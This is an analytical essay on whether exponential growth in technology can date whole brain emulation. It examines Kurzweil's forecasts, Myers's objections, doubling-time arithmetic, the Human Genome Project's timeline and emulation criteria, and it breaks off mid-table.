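# Does exponential growth in technology give a date for whole brain emulation?

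## The claim, the objection and the arithmetic behind both

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to build a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. A model that matches only the outputs is a simulation, and may work differently inside. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The most discussed route begins with a preserved brain. Technicians would cut it into very thin layers, image every layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into software that computes how such neurons behave. Other proposals involve scanning a living brain from within, or replacing it piece by piece. Popular writers call all of these "uploading".

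The best-known predictions of when a brain will be emulated come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, and they rest on exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. For a cost that falls exponentially, the equivalent is a halving time. In a set of questions and answers about his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the doubling time of information technology at about a year, whether measured by price-performance, bandwidth or capacity, and said that the resolution of brain scanners was improving at roughly the same pace. One doubling a year compounds to a factor of about a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. Kurzweil argues that people who expect brain emulation to take a century are assuming linear progress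 when they should assume exponential progress, and that early doubters of the Human Genome Project made the same mistake.

Kurzweil concedes that nobody can predict which company, design or standard will win, but he argues that thousands of unpredictable projects add up to a smooth curve for technology overall. He compares this to a gas, where the path of one molecule is unpredictable but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very well. The argument is reasonable for computing power per dollar. It is less clear whether it applies to a working emulation, which could be a general capability or one very large project.

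### The exchange of August 2010

In August 2010 technology sites reported that Kurzweil expected engineers to reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade. The biologist PZ Myers, of the University of Minnesota, Morris, wrote a furious reply, mostly about Kurzweil's argument that the genome contains the brain's design. The genome has three billion base pairs, which is six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. By Kurzweil's reckoning, compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concerns the brain, and those 25 million bytes are equivalent to about a million lines of code.

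Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, rejected the first step. He wrote that the genome holds a collection of molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and that the brain comes out of a long development in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He pointed out that biologists could not read the function of RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long, from its sequence. They had to work it out by experiment, altering one protein and measuring what happened to others.

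Kurzweil answered that Myers had misreported him. He had said two decades, and had promised only enough reverse engineering to understand the brain's basic principles of operation. He based the two decades on his general view that progress is exponential in every aspect of the work, including the scanners, the databases that hold their output and the computers that run the models. He said he had offered the genome calculation as evidence that the brain's design is simpler than people suppose, not as a method for reverse engineering it. He also argued that the design contains much less information than the number of neurons suggests, because the cerebellum repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

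In a second post on 21 August, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers accepted the repetition but denied that it helped much. Pyramidal neurons, a standard cell of the cortex, share a recognisable form, but each has its own shape and connections, and he held that those differences matter. He compared the genome argument to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and then claiming to know how little information it takes to make every operating system and computer game.

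He objected that Kurzweil had given "no baseline value for his exponential growth claim" and had no way to measure how much we know about the brain, how much we need to know, or how fast we will learn it. He did not care whether the estimate was ten years or twenty, and asked why it should not be five or fifty. He also asked what method anyone would use for the reverse engineering. He suggested combining physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development, and expected a long slog in all four.

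The genome dispute is related to the complaint about the baseline. Twenty-five million bytes could have served as a measurable target for a project to reach. Myers gave good reasons to think the number was wrong. Kurzweil then said that the calculation was not part of his strategy for reverse engineering, so it could not serve as the target even if it were right. That left him with a growth rate but no stated figure for how much growth was needed.

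### Two goals and their dates

Kurzweil's two-decade estimate was for understanding the brain's principles of operation, which is a different goal from emulating a particular brain. A neuroscientist could know how cortex works in general without having a record of the connections in any one person's cortex. Myers made the same distinction when he remarked that a uniform array of identical modules would fail as a generic human brain, and even more badly as a copy of Kurzweil's.

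Kurzweil accepts that one could in theory copy everything in a brain without understanding it, but he doubts this would work in practice. Until someone knows how the brain works, nobody can tell which details the scanner has to capture. Recording the overall level of a neurotransmitter might be enough, for example, or the position and shape of its molecules might matter too. So he expects uploading to come some years after understanding, which means a date for understanding gives at best the earliest date for emulation.

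Kurzweil has published dates for both goals, and for two other events that readers often confuse with them, the Turing test and the Singularity. A machine passes the Turing test when judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. The Singularity is his name for the point at which people merge with machine intelligence and multiply their own many millions of times. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that he has kept to 2029 for the Turing test since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He also gave 2029 when O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him about his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* and how soon anyone could build a functioning artificial brain. Nathaniel Rich (2024) reports in his New York Times review that the 2024 book puts uploading in the early 2040s. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*, which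 lists the book's main points, gives the same years for nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, to copy a living person's memories and personality.

| Goal | Date | Where Kurzweil gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective models of all of the brain | mid-2020s | On the 2005 book |
| Understanding the brain's basic principles | by about 2030 | Reply to Myers, 2010 |
| A machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Books of 1999, 2005 and 2024 |
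| A functioning artificial brain | 2029 | Interview on the 2012 book |
| Uploading a particular person's brain | end of the 2030s | 2005 book |
| Uploading a particular person's brain | early 2040s | 2024 book, as Rich reports it |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Books of 2005 and 2024 |

Kurzweil's dates for machine intelligence have hardly changed. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he said that the Turing test might be passed earlier than he had predicted, but that he was sticking with 2045. His date for uploading is now a few years later than his original one, which he had called conservative.

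Kurzweil's predictions in magazines vary more. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, he expected nanobots to make a complete scan of every neural feature within thirty years. An interviewer in MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* understood him to mean that scanning people and re-creating them in computers would become routine in the second half of the century. Both can be true, since a first success may come decades before a routine service, but "Kurzweil's date for uploading" could then refer to either event.

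He would count an upload as successful once a human judge could not distinguish it from the original person. That standard is also looser than the word "emulation" suggests, because it tests outputs, and a good enough simulation might pass it.

### From a growth rate to a date

The formula that both sides need takes three lines. Call the measured present value of the growing quantity its starting value, S (the "baseline" that Myers asked for). Call the value at which the goal counts as reached the target, T. If the quantity doubles every D years, then after t years it has grown to

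S × 2^(t ÷ D)

Set this equal to T and divide both sides by S. Then take the logarithm to base 2, which is the number of doublings that it takes to get from 1 to a given number. The result is

**time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting value)**

For a falling cost, put the halving time in place of the doubling time and turn the ratio upside down.

As an example, Myers wrote that a penny in the bank today does not mean a million dollars in his retirement fund in 20 years. A million dollars is a hundred million cents, so the penny has to double log₂(100,000,000) ≈ 26.6 times. At 5% interest, money doubles in about 14.2 years, so this would take about 378 years. After 20 years, the account would hold less than three cents. To reach a million dollars in 20 years, the money would have to double every nine months, which requires an interest rate of about 150% a year.

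Myers is right that growth at 5% is as exponential as growth at 150%, so calling growth exponential doesn't settle the question. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, the penny grows to about $10,500 after 20 years. That is 1% of the goal, and a sceptic checking the balance would think the goal was still far off, but the account reaches $1 million less than seven years later. Kurzweil says most forecasters lack an intuition for this, and the arithmetic supports him, provided that the rate is real and that it lasts.

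The formula also gives a kind of answer to Myers's question about five years or fifty. With one doubling a year, a target five years away is 32 times the starting value, and one fifty years away is about a quadrillion times the starting value. Kurzweil's two decades amount to a factor of about a million. One could ask whether a millionfold improvement in the resolution of 2010's scanners or the speed of its computers would be enough. But Kurzweil had promised an understanding of principles, and he never said what a million times the understanding of 2010 would be.

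People can at least measure the rate of growth, by running the formula backwards. Kurzweil writes that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when his 2005 book came out. That is 13.5 doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which agrees with the figure he gives elsewhere. It is also a third longer than the one-year doubling time he was using in 2005. Correcting that error lengthens every wait by a third, so a projection of 15 years becomes one of 20, and the penny takes 35 years instead of 26.6.

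### What a wrong number costs

In some cases, it matters less than Myers implies that nobody has measured the starting value properly. The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the target and the starting value. If a forecaster overstates the starting value tenfold, reaching the target takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, more doublings than predicted. At a doubling time of one year, the forecast is then 3.3 years too early, which is a small error for an event decades away. A thousandfold error shifts the date by about ten years, and errors of the same size in the target shift it by just as much.

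Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain's functions would take 10^16 calculations per second, and that capturing the individual details of one brain would take 10^19. The second figure is a thousand times the first, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, the gap is only about ten years. He accordingly expected a thousand dollars to buy the smaller amount around 2020 and the larger in the early 2030s.

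The same goes for his date of 2045. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts traces that date largely to an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. If hardware doubles every year, a guess ten times too low moves the date only to 2048, so imprecision in the guess is a small problem. The forecast could also fail because enough hardware may not produce the disruption.

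All of this depends on fast doubling. With a doubling time of seven years, the same tenfold error puts the forecast off by 23 years and the thousandfold error by 70, rather than by part of a decade. Myers's demand for a baseline then becomes a serious one.

A technology can also spread quickly while its output per dollar improves slowly. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* complained that Kurzweil had picked the technologies that fit his law and left out the others. In the comments, one reader objected that Kurzweil liked to plot total installed solar capacity, which was growing very quickly, when the question was how much power a dollar would buy. Another found US laboratory data, then running to 2010, and put the doubling time of solar output per dollar at about a decade. At that rate, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by about 33 years. A forecaster who uses the growth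 rate of installed capacity to predict when output per dollar will reach some goal will get a date that is far too early, even though every number in the calculation is correct.

Choosing the right curve can fix that problem, but the objection is strongest where the quantity has no unit. Taking a logarithm requires a ratio, and nobody can divide what we need to know about the brain by what we already know. Kurzweil's optimism is not a measurement, and neither is Myers's own estimate that neuroscience has only scratched the surface.

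The date depends on which of Kurzweil's examples of progress is used as the starting value. In 2005 he cited models of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which has more than half of the brain's neurons. If progress is measured by the number of neurons in modelled regions, less than one doubling remained, and at one doubling a year the whole brain would have been modelled by 2006. Kurzweil also cited an IBM project to simulate about 10,000 cortical neurons. A human brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, ten million times as many, so starting from that simulation takes 23 doublings and gives 2028.

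Two counts of neurons from the same page, projected at the same rate, therefore give dates more than twenty years apart. The second date happens to fall near Kurzweil's, but that is no reason to prefer it. Neither count measures how well anyone understands what the neurons do, because a crude model of a neuron adds one to the count just as an excellent model does. Counting more accurately would not fix this, because someone would first have to decide what to count.

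A claim that exponential growth will bring whole brain emulation by a particular year therefore has to supply four things:

1. A unit for the quantity that is growing, such that two people who measure it get the same answer, and such that more of it brings the goal nearer.
2. A starting value in that unit, measured, with the year of the measurement.
3. A rate, given as a doubling time, with the data behind it.
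4. A target in the same unit, together with the test of quality that a finished emulation must pass.

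## Why the Human Genome Project could be given a date

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the sequence of human DNA. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and a human genome is about three billion bases long. The US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for most of the project. It began in 1990 and was scheduled to take fifteen years. Its leaders announced in April 2003 that it was complete.

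The Human Genome Project is one of Kurzweil's favourite examples. He told Fortune that critics called the project impossible when it was only 1% done after seven years, but that it was exactly on schedule, because 1% doubled every year for seven years comes to 100%. Kurzweil (2006) instead said that laboratories had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome in 1990 and 2% of it ten years later. In both versions, as with the penny in the bank, the last few doublings add nearly all of the total.

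The two versions cannot both be right. If a project is 1% complete in its seventh year and the completed share doubles every year, it is 8% complete in its tenth year, not 2%.

### What the laboratories had sequenced, and when

How much of the genome had been sequenced at a given time depends on the quality of sequence counted. Laboratories copied long stretches of DNA in bacteria, broke each copy into random fragments, read the fragments by machine and used software to join them where they overlapped. This produced a working draft, which was good enough for finding genes but had gaps and uncertain letters. Technicians then filled the gaps and resolved the uncertain letters to produce "finished" sequence. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American work, noted in 1998 that finishing took more labour than the first pass, and that draft sequence was entering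 the public databases about twice as fast as finished sequence.

That probably explains why the figures for the late 1990s disagree. In August 1997 the National Library of Medicine reported that GenBank, the public database where laboratories deposit sequences, held nearly 10% of the human genome. *Managing "Big Science"* (Lambright 2002), a management history of the project, gives 4% for May 1998 and 5% for that September, and NHGRI gave 6% for that autumn. According to Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Robert Waterston, who ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, later told a conference that the laboratories had a "disappointing 10 percent" in 1998. The lower figures are for completed sequence, and the higher ones most likely include draft sequence.

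Two years later, by about March 2000, GenBank held 2.18 billion human bases, up from one billion four months earlier, according to an announcement in the archives of the Department of Energy (2022). The Sanger Institute's *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing* (2000) reported the project's progress in May, and NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) updated it in June. The department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory published a scorecard of goals and results up to 2003. The consortium described the final product in *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004). Euchromatin is the part of the genome that contains nearly all the genes.

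| Date | Finished | Draft or better | Capacity, bases a year | Cost per base | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | – | 0.01% | – | $10 | Kurzweil |
| Aug 1997 | – | nearly 10% | – | – | National Library of Medicine |
| May 1998 | 4% | – | – | – | Lambright |
| Oct 1998 | 6% | – | 90 million | about $0.50 | NHGRI's 1998 plan |
| Nov 1999 | – | about 33% | – | – | Department of Energy |
| Mar 2000 | – | about 73% | – | – | Department of Energy |
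| May 2000 | 20% | 85% | – | – | Sanger Institute |
| June 2000 | 24% | 85% | – | – | NHGRI |
| Nov 2002 | – | – | over 1,400 million | under $0.09 | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Apr 2003 | 99% of the gene-containing part | – | – | – | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Oct 2004 | about 99% of the euchromatin | – | – | – | *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* |

Kurzweil's account fits the project's start and finish. Growing from one ten-thousandth of the genome to all of it takes log₂(10,000), or 13.3, doublings, and the project took about thirteen years. His 1% was too low, but when doubling is fast, that error changes the predicted finish date only a little. One doubling a year from 1% in late 1997 gives a finish in the middle of 2004. Starting from Lambright's 4% in May 1998 gives the start of 2003, and starting from Waterston's 10% gives late 2001 or 2002. So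 anyone who took the finished share in 1998 and assumed a yearly doubling would have been right to within a few months.

Between the endpoints, though, the doubling time varied. Finished sequence doubled about every eleven months from October 1998 to May 2000, then about every fifteen until April 2003. Sequence of any quality more than doubled in four months over the winter of 1999–2000. In June 2000 NHGRI reported that the laboratories had produced more than 60% of their sequence in the previous six months. Someone who fitted a curve to that winter's figures would have expected the whole genome within about seven weeks. Instead, work on the draft slowed because the easy parts were nearly done, and finishing took three more years.

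The 1998 figure was also low partly by choice. Lambright says the project had spent a billion dollars by then, but very little of it on sequencing human DNA. James Watson, its first director, wanted maps of the chromosomes first, and the laboratories were practising on smaller genomes such as the roundworm's. If they had started on human DNA in 1990, they would have sequenced more of it by year seven, and the curve afterwards would have been flatter. The 1% in Kurzweil's story therefore reflects the order of the work as well as the growth of the technology.

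He is right that the critics who extrapolated in a straight line were wrong. A billion dollars for 4% of the genome implied $25 billion for all of it, which was far too high. But the people running the project weren't forecasting that way.

### What the planners could count

The project's 1993 plan, Collins and Galas's *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, already assumed exponential growth. It set targets for 1998 of 50 million bases a year in sequencing capacity and 80 million bases in total, from all organisms. By October 1998 the laboratories had sequenced 180 million human bases and 111 million from other species, far more than the planned total.

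In their 1993 plan, Collins and Galas treated exponential growth as something that funding would produce. They expected sequencing to cost 50 cents a base by 1996, as planned, but warned that laboratories would still be too slow to sequence a whole human genome. To finish by 2005, they wrote, the project needed an immediate $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. Their goals also assumed an overall budget of $200 million a year, but the government was then providing $171 million.

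The project's planners could set a date because they knew roughly how long the genome was and could count bases. To check their accuracy, the centres compared different laboratories' readings of the same stretch of DNA and used error probabilities from the software that read the machines' output.

They also had a standard of quality, which was at most one error in 10,000 bases. NHGRI's justification was that when biologists compare two people's DNA, nearly all the differences they find should be real. Two human genomes differ at roughly one base in a thousand, so at the official standard an error is about ten times rarer than a real difference. A target like this could be debated with numbers. Waterston and John Sulston, the head of the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, had earlier urged Collins to accept 99.9% accuracy to go faster, but at that level errors would have been about as common as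 real differences.

Cost was harder to measure. Collins and Galas called it complex and uncertain, because laboratories used different methods and the cost depended heavily on accuracy. NHGRI put the cost of the working draft at about $300 million, or roughly ten cents a base. It pointed out that the $3 billion often given as the cost of sequencing the genome, which would be a dollar a base, was the original estimate for fifteen years of research of many kinds, including other species, new technology and ethics. A forecast that started from the wrong figure would be off by a factor of ten.

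The 1998 plan set dated goals in these units. The laboratories were to have a draft of at least 90% of the genome and a finished sequence of a third of it by the end of 2001. The complete sequence was due by the end of 2003, two years earlier than first planned. They were also to reach a capacity of at least 500 million finished bases a year, at less than 25 cents each. That minimum was too low for the deadline. With 94% of the genome still to finish, the work would have taken more than five and a half years at 500 million bases a year, even if the laboratories had reached that speed on the first day. They had little more than five years left.

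They did much better than the minimum. By November 2002, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, capacity was over 1,400 million bases a year and the cost was below 9 cents.

### Machines, money and a rival

In January 1998 Applied Biosystems, a leading maker of sequencing machines, completed a much faster model. Its president saw more profit in owning genome data than in selling machines alone, and partnered with Craig Venter, a biologist who had left the National Institutes of Health. In May they announced a new company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for $300 million. Venter planned to skip the mapping stage, break the whole genome into fragments at once, and use a supercomputer to reassemble it.

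Lambright describes how the public project reacted within days. The Wellcome Trust doubled its support for the Sanger Centre to $330 million. NIH put in tens of millions more, and the public laboratories bought the same machines as Celera. Tony White, who ran Celera's parent company, which sold the machines, said "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business". Collins stopped mapping and moved everyone to sequencing. He concentrated new money on five of the sixteen centres, which ended up with 85% of the work, and phoned their directors every Friday. Waterston's laboratory grew to 200 people and ran nineteen hours a day. In 1999 the consortium moved the draft's deadline from December 2001 to the spring of 2000, according to The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome*.

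In 2000, Waterston attributed the acceleration to better machines and to competition from Venter's rival sequencing project.

How much Celera mattered is disputed. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) reports that Collins admitted Celera's announcement had a "crystallizing effect", but insisted that the public laboratories would have kept to the earlier date even if Celera had dropped out. Richard Gibbs, who ran the centre at Baylor College of Medicine, said they had been ready to make the move for some time. Both men had an obvious interest in saying so, but Lambright reports that Collins was discussing how to speed up the project with his centre directors in December 1997, five months before Celera's announcement.

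Sequencing capacity grew because costs fell and spending rose. In October 1998 the laboratories could sequence 90 million bases a year at about 50 cents each, which comes to $45 million a year. In November 2002 they could sequence 1,400 million a year at about 9 cents each, which comes to $126 million a year. Capacity had doubled about four times. Falling costs account for about two and a half of those doublings, and extra money for the other one and a half. Celera's results also show that the rate of sequencing depended on how many machines someone was willing to buy. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001) reports that Celera produced 14.8 billion bases of raw sequence in nine months, which it then combined with the public data.

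Kurzweil could argue that a trend like this counts as a law, and that Celera is exactly what it predicts. On his view, when costs fall, entrepreneurs turn up, rivals panic and funders pay, and nobody needs to know in advance who they will be. I think this is partly right, but even without particular names, the claim still depends on funders paying.

The genome trend was real, but it held only as long as governments and charities kept increasing their spending, and a forecast that omits this condition is overstated. Such funding is not guaranteed. In 1993, early in the genome project, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, although the energy of accelerators had been growing exponentially for decades.

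### What "complete" meant in 2003

The 1998 plan promised the complete human sequence. In a footnote, NHGRI defined this as the DNA that current technology could reliably copy and sequence. The definition exempted the centromeres (the pinched regions where the two halves of a chromosome meet) and other long stretches of highly repetitive DNA. NHGRI estimated in 2000 that these regions make up about a tenth of the genome. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* reports that some members of the plan's review committee worried that, without a more detailed definition, someone could simply declare the sequence complete when 2003 arrived.

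Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists the goal more exactly as 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome at 99.99% accuracy. The laboratories beat that standard by reaching 99%. Collins called the result the end of the high-throughput phase, but Powledge's *Human genome project complete* said the sequence was "not completely complete" and might never be, with about 400 gaps remaining in the gene-containing part. By October 2004 the consortium had reduced the gaps to 341 and the errors to about one in 100,000 bases, a tenth of the rate the standard allowed. ACGT's *Tales of drafty genomes* (2014) points out that the sequence was then 93.5% complete when measured against the whole genome.

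The planners had been open about the exemption, which had been in print for five years, and biologists got nearly all the genes. But the exemption affects what we can conclude about forecasting from the project. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* argues that the genome was the perfect example for Kurzweil because its difficulty was linear, with the last 10% as hard as the first. That is roughly true of the part of the genome the standard covered, but the planners had left out the rest because it was far harder.

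Going from 93.5% of the genome to a sequence without gaps took eighteen years. If the finished share had doubled every year, it would have taken about five weeks. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, another international group, published the gapless sequence in 2022, adding nearly 200 million bases. It lacked the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023. The old machines read DNA in short pieces, and software cannot place a piece from a repetitive stretch much longer than the piece itself, so the researchers needed new machines that read far longer pieces. If the 1998 plan had required every base, the project would have missed its deadline by almost two decades.

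### The price of a genome since 2003

Sequencing became much cheaper during those eighteen years, which makes the delay more striking. The fall in price is also the best test of Kurzweil's claim about rates. He wrote in Scientific American that the price of sequencing had halved every year, from $10 a base in 1990 to under a penny. At that rate it would have reached a penny by 2000, but the official figure for 2002 was still close to 9 cents. His other figures, $10 in 1990 and 2 cents in 2004, imply a halving every nineteen months, and the official figures for 1998 and 2002 imply one about every twenty months. The price fell steadily, but much more slowly than he said. At this rate, a thousandfold fall takes sixteen years instead of ten.

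Since 2001 NHGRI has tracked what its sequencing centres spend to sequence a human-sized genome. The rounded figures fall into three periods:

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7 million | 19 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7 million | $8,000 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $8,000 | $500 | 32 months |

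The sudden fall in cost began around the start of 2008, when the centres replaced the Human Genome Project's method with machines that read millions of short fragments in parallel. Once all the centres had switched, the cost fell more slowly. Since 2022 manufacturers have advertised genomes for $200 and then for about $100, but these prices usually cover the chemicals and leave out staff and many other costs.

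In October 2007, a forecaster had six years of good data showing a steady decline in the cost of sequencing a genome. By extending that trend four years, the forecaster would have predicted a cost of about $1.3 million, which was about 150 times too high. A forecaster in October 2011 who extended the trend of the previous four years would have predicted a one-dollar genome by the start of 2017, when the actual cost was still about $1,000. Both forecasters had measurements of the current cost and its rate of decline, but their predictions would have failed because the rate changed.

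Part of the fall in price comes from a change in the product. The Human Genome Project had to assemble its sequence without an existing one to work from. Later machines produce short fragments that software lines up against the project's sequence, which is easier but gives a less complete result.

### What carries over to brains

Mapping a brain resembles the genome project in several ways. A preserved brain has a fixed volume, and laboratories can record how many cubic millimetres they have imaged and what each one cost. Software traces the neurons through the images and people correct its mistakes, much as the genome project produced a draft and then finished it. The work divides easily among centres, and funders can speed it up by buying more microscopes. If someone fixes the resolution and the permitted error rate in advance, it is reasonable to ask for a date for imaging and tracing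 one brain.

The genome planners could exempt a tenth of the genome because biologists were confident that it contained few genes. Planners of a whole brain emulation could not make a similar exemption, because nobody yet knows which parts of a brain's wiring an emulation could do without.

The genome project could also combine DNA from different donors. About 70% of its sequence came from one person and the rest from nineteen others, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024). An emulation has to copy one particular brain, and slicing that brain destroys it. If a machine ruins a slice, the technicians cannot replace it with one from someone else's brain.

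The largest difference is in what each project has to deliver. The Human Genome Project was finished once the laboratories had the sequence. Kurzweil himself writes that finishing it was "just the beginning" of the more daunting work of understanding the genome. A brain map is only an input to an emulation, since someone must still work out how the mapped neurons behave. Kurzweil's two decades were for understanding how the brain works, and the equivalent task in genetics, understanding the genome, has no defined end against which to measure progress. A commenter on Skepticblog added that biologists had understood the working parts of the genetic code for many years before they sequenced the genome. They knew what a base was and what it did, while neuroscientists have no equally settled account of the parts they would be counting.

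## Defining the target: what would count as an emulated brain

Nobody has written an agreed definition of an emulated brain, though the genome planners could state in a footnote what they would count as the complete human sequence. In the field's first roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote that emulation appears to have a well-defined goal, whereas artificial intelligence had no clear measure of how far it was from success. To turn that goal into a target, a forecaster has to choose a species, the share of its neurons that the model must include, and how finely the model must represent them. The forecaster also has to say what the model must do, how to test it, and whether it must copy one individual or only a typical member of the species.

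The choice of species alone can move a date by decades. Muir (2026), in the Allen Institute article *How far are we from human brain simulation*, writes that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human brain emulation might come within our lifetime. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, give about 140,000 neurons for an adult fruit fly, 70 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human. Going by neuron counts alone, the human target is about 19 doublings beyond the fly and 10 beyond the mouse. If the number of neurons a method could handle doubled every year, a method that worked for flies today would reach human scale in about 19 years, or in about 135 if each doubling took seven years.

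### Matching the outputs or matching the causes

Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means running one machine's programs on another by imitating the first machine's low-level workings.

In a footnote they state mathematically what it means for a model to share a system's causes as well as its outputs. Suppose a system has a state x, and at each step a rule f works out the next state from the current one and the input I:

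x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with output O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Two programs can therefore give identical outputs even though only one is an emulation.

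Requiring a brain model to match the original exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the model no longer resembles the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the model does something the original might have done.

An earlier edition of Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the distinction with a language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the real memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far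 too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a program can fit every page without matching that state.

Some writers omit the condition on causes. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. A good enough imitator would meet that definition, and would also pass Kurzweil's test with a human judge.

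The stricter definition also has a loophole. It requires the causes to match "at a chosen level" of biological detail, and the modeller chooses that level. A very crude model can satisfy the definition if the level is coarse enough, so the definition excludes little until someone specifies the level.

### Eleven levels of detail

The 2008 roadmap defines the target with a scale that Sandberg and Bostrom adapted from one John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 adds something to the one before. A spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal, and an ion channel is a pore that lets charged atoms through the cell's membrane.

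| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as working units, wired as in the species generally |
| 3 | Analog network population | Activity of neurons or groups of neurons, averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons, and the changing state of synapses |
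| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
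| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models further down the table need less theory but more data and computing power. To build a model at level 1, someone must already know what each part of the brain is for. At level 10 the physics is familiar, but a scanner would have to locate every molecule.

Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the workshop participants on which level an emulation would need, and the consensus seemed to be levels 4 to 6. Two people thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought parts of the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Fiala expected that an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals contribute. The roadmap's acknowledgements name thirteen participants, so the usual answer of "levels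 4 to 6" began as a small group's informed guess.

Any answer short of the last row assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on small-scale details. Engineers can predict how a laser behaves without following each of its atoms, but nobody can predict turbulent water accurately without modelling the small eddies as well. If brains have such a separation at some scale, a modeller can ignore everything finer. If they don't, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible and no date is correct.

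They add that the first emulation may need more detail than later ones, because its builders won't yet know what they can leave out. The date of the first success therefore depends on how much detail the builders include to be safe, which may be much more than a brain model needs.

### One brain or a typical one

The same roadmap has a separate scale for what the finished model must do. It begins with a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts, which Sandberg and Bostrom count as milestones, not emulations. A "functional" emulation produces a fair range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation has the species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn.

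An "individual" emulation has to resemble the original brain's activity more closely than any other brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom say that someone familiar with an animal should be able to recognise it from its emulation. This standard is demanding because two flies of the same species are already very alike, and an emulation of one has to resemble it more closely than the other fly does.

Beyond that, Sandberg and Bostrom list emulations that could fill a person's social role, have the same conscious experiences, or count as the same person, but they set all three aside as too poorly understood to examine. Kurzweil's judge belongs with the social role, for which they mention a "personalized Turing test" given by people who know the original.

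### The criteria of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues tried to make the definition more exact. In the earlier edition, they call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the real brain's neurons. A model of a human brain could therefore lack up to 8.6 billion neurons, from any part of the brain. Neurons are packed much more densely in some regions than in others, so a model could in principle leave out a large, sparsely populated region and still qualify. The later edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, which mostly prevents this.

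On an exponential curve, going from 90% to 95% takes less than a tenth of a doubling, or about a month at one doubling a year. But the final steps can take much longer, as in the genome project, where the last 6.5% of the genome took eighteen years to sequence.

They also grade models on seven biological scales. The last column of the table gives their requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", in the wording of the later edition. In the table, plasticity is how connections change with experience. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. A point neuron is a model cell with no shape, which adds up its inputs and fires, while a compartment model divides the cell into many small parts.

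| Scale | Steps, from pure simulation upwards | Required minimum |
|---|---|---|
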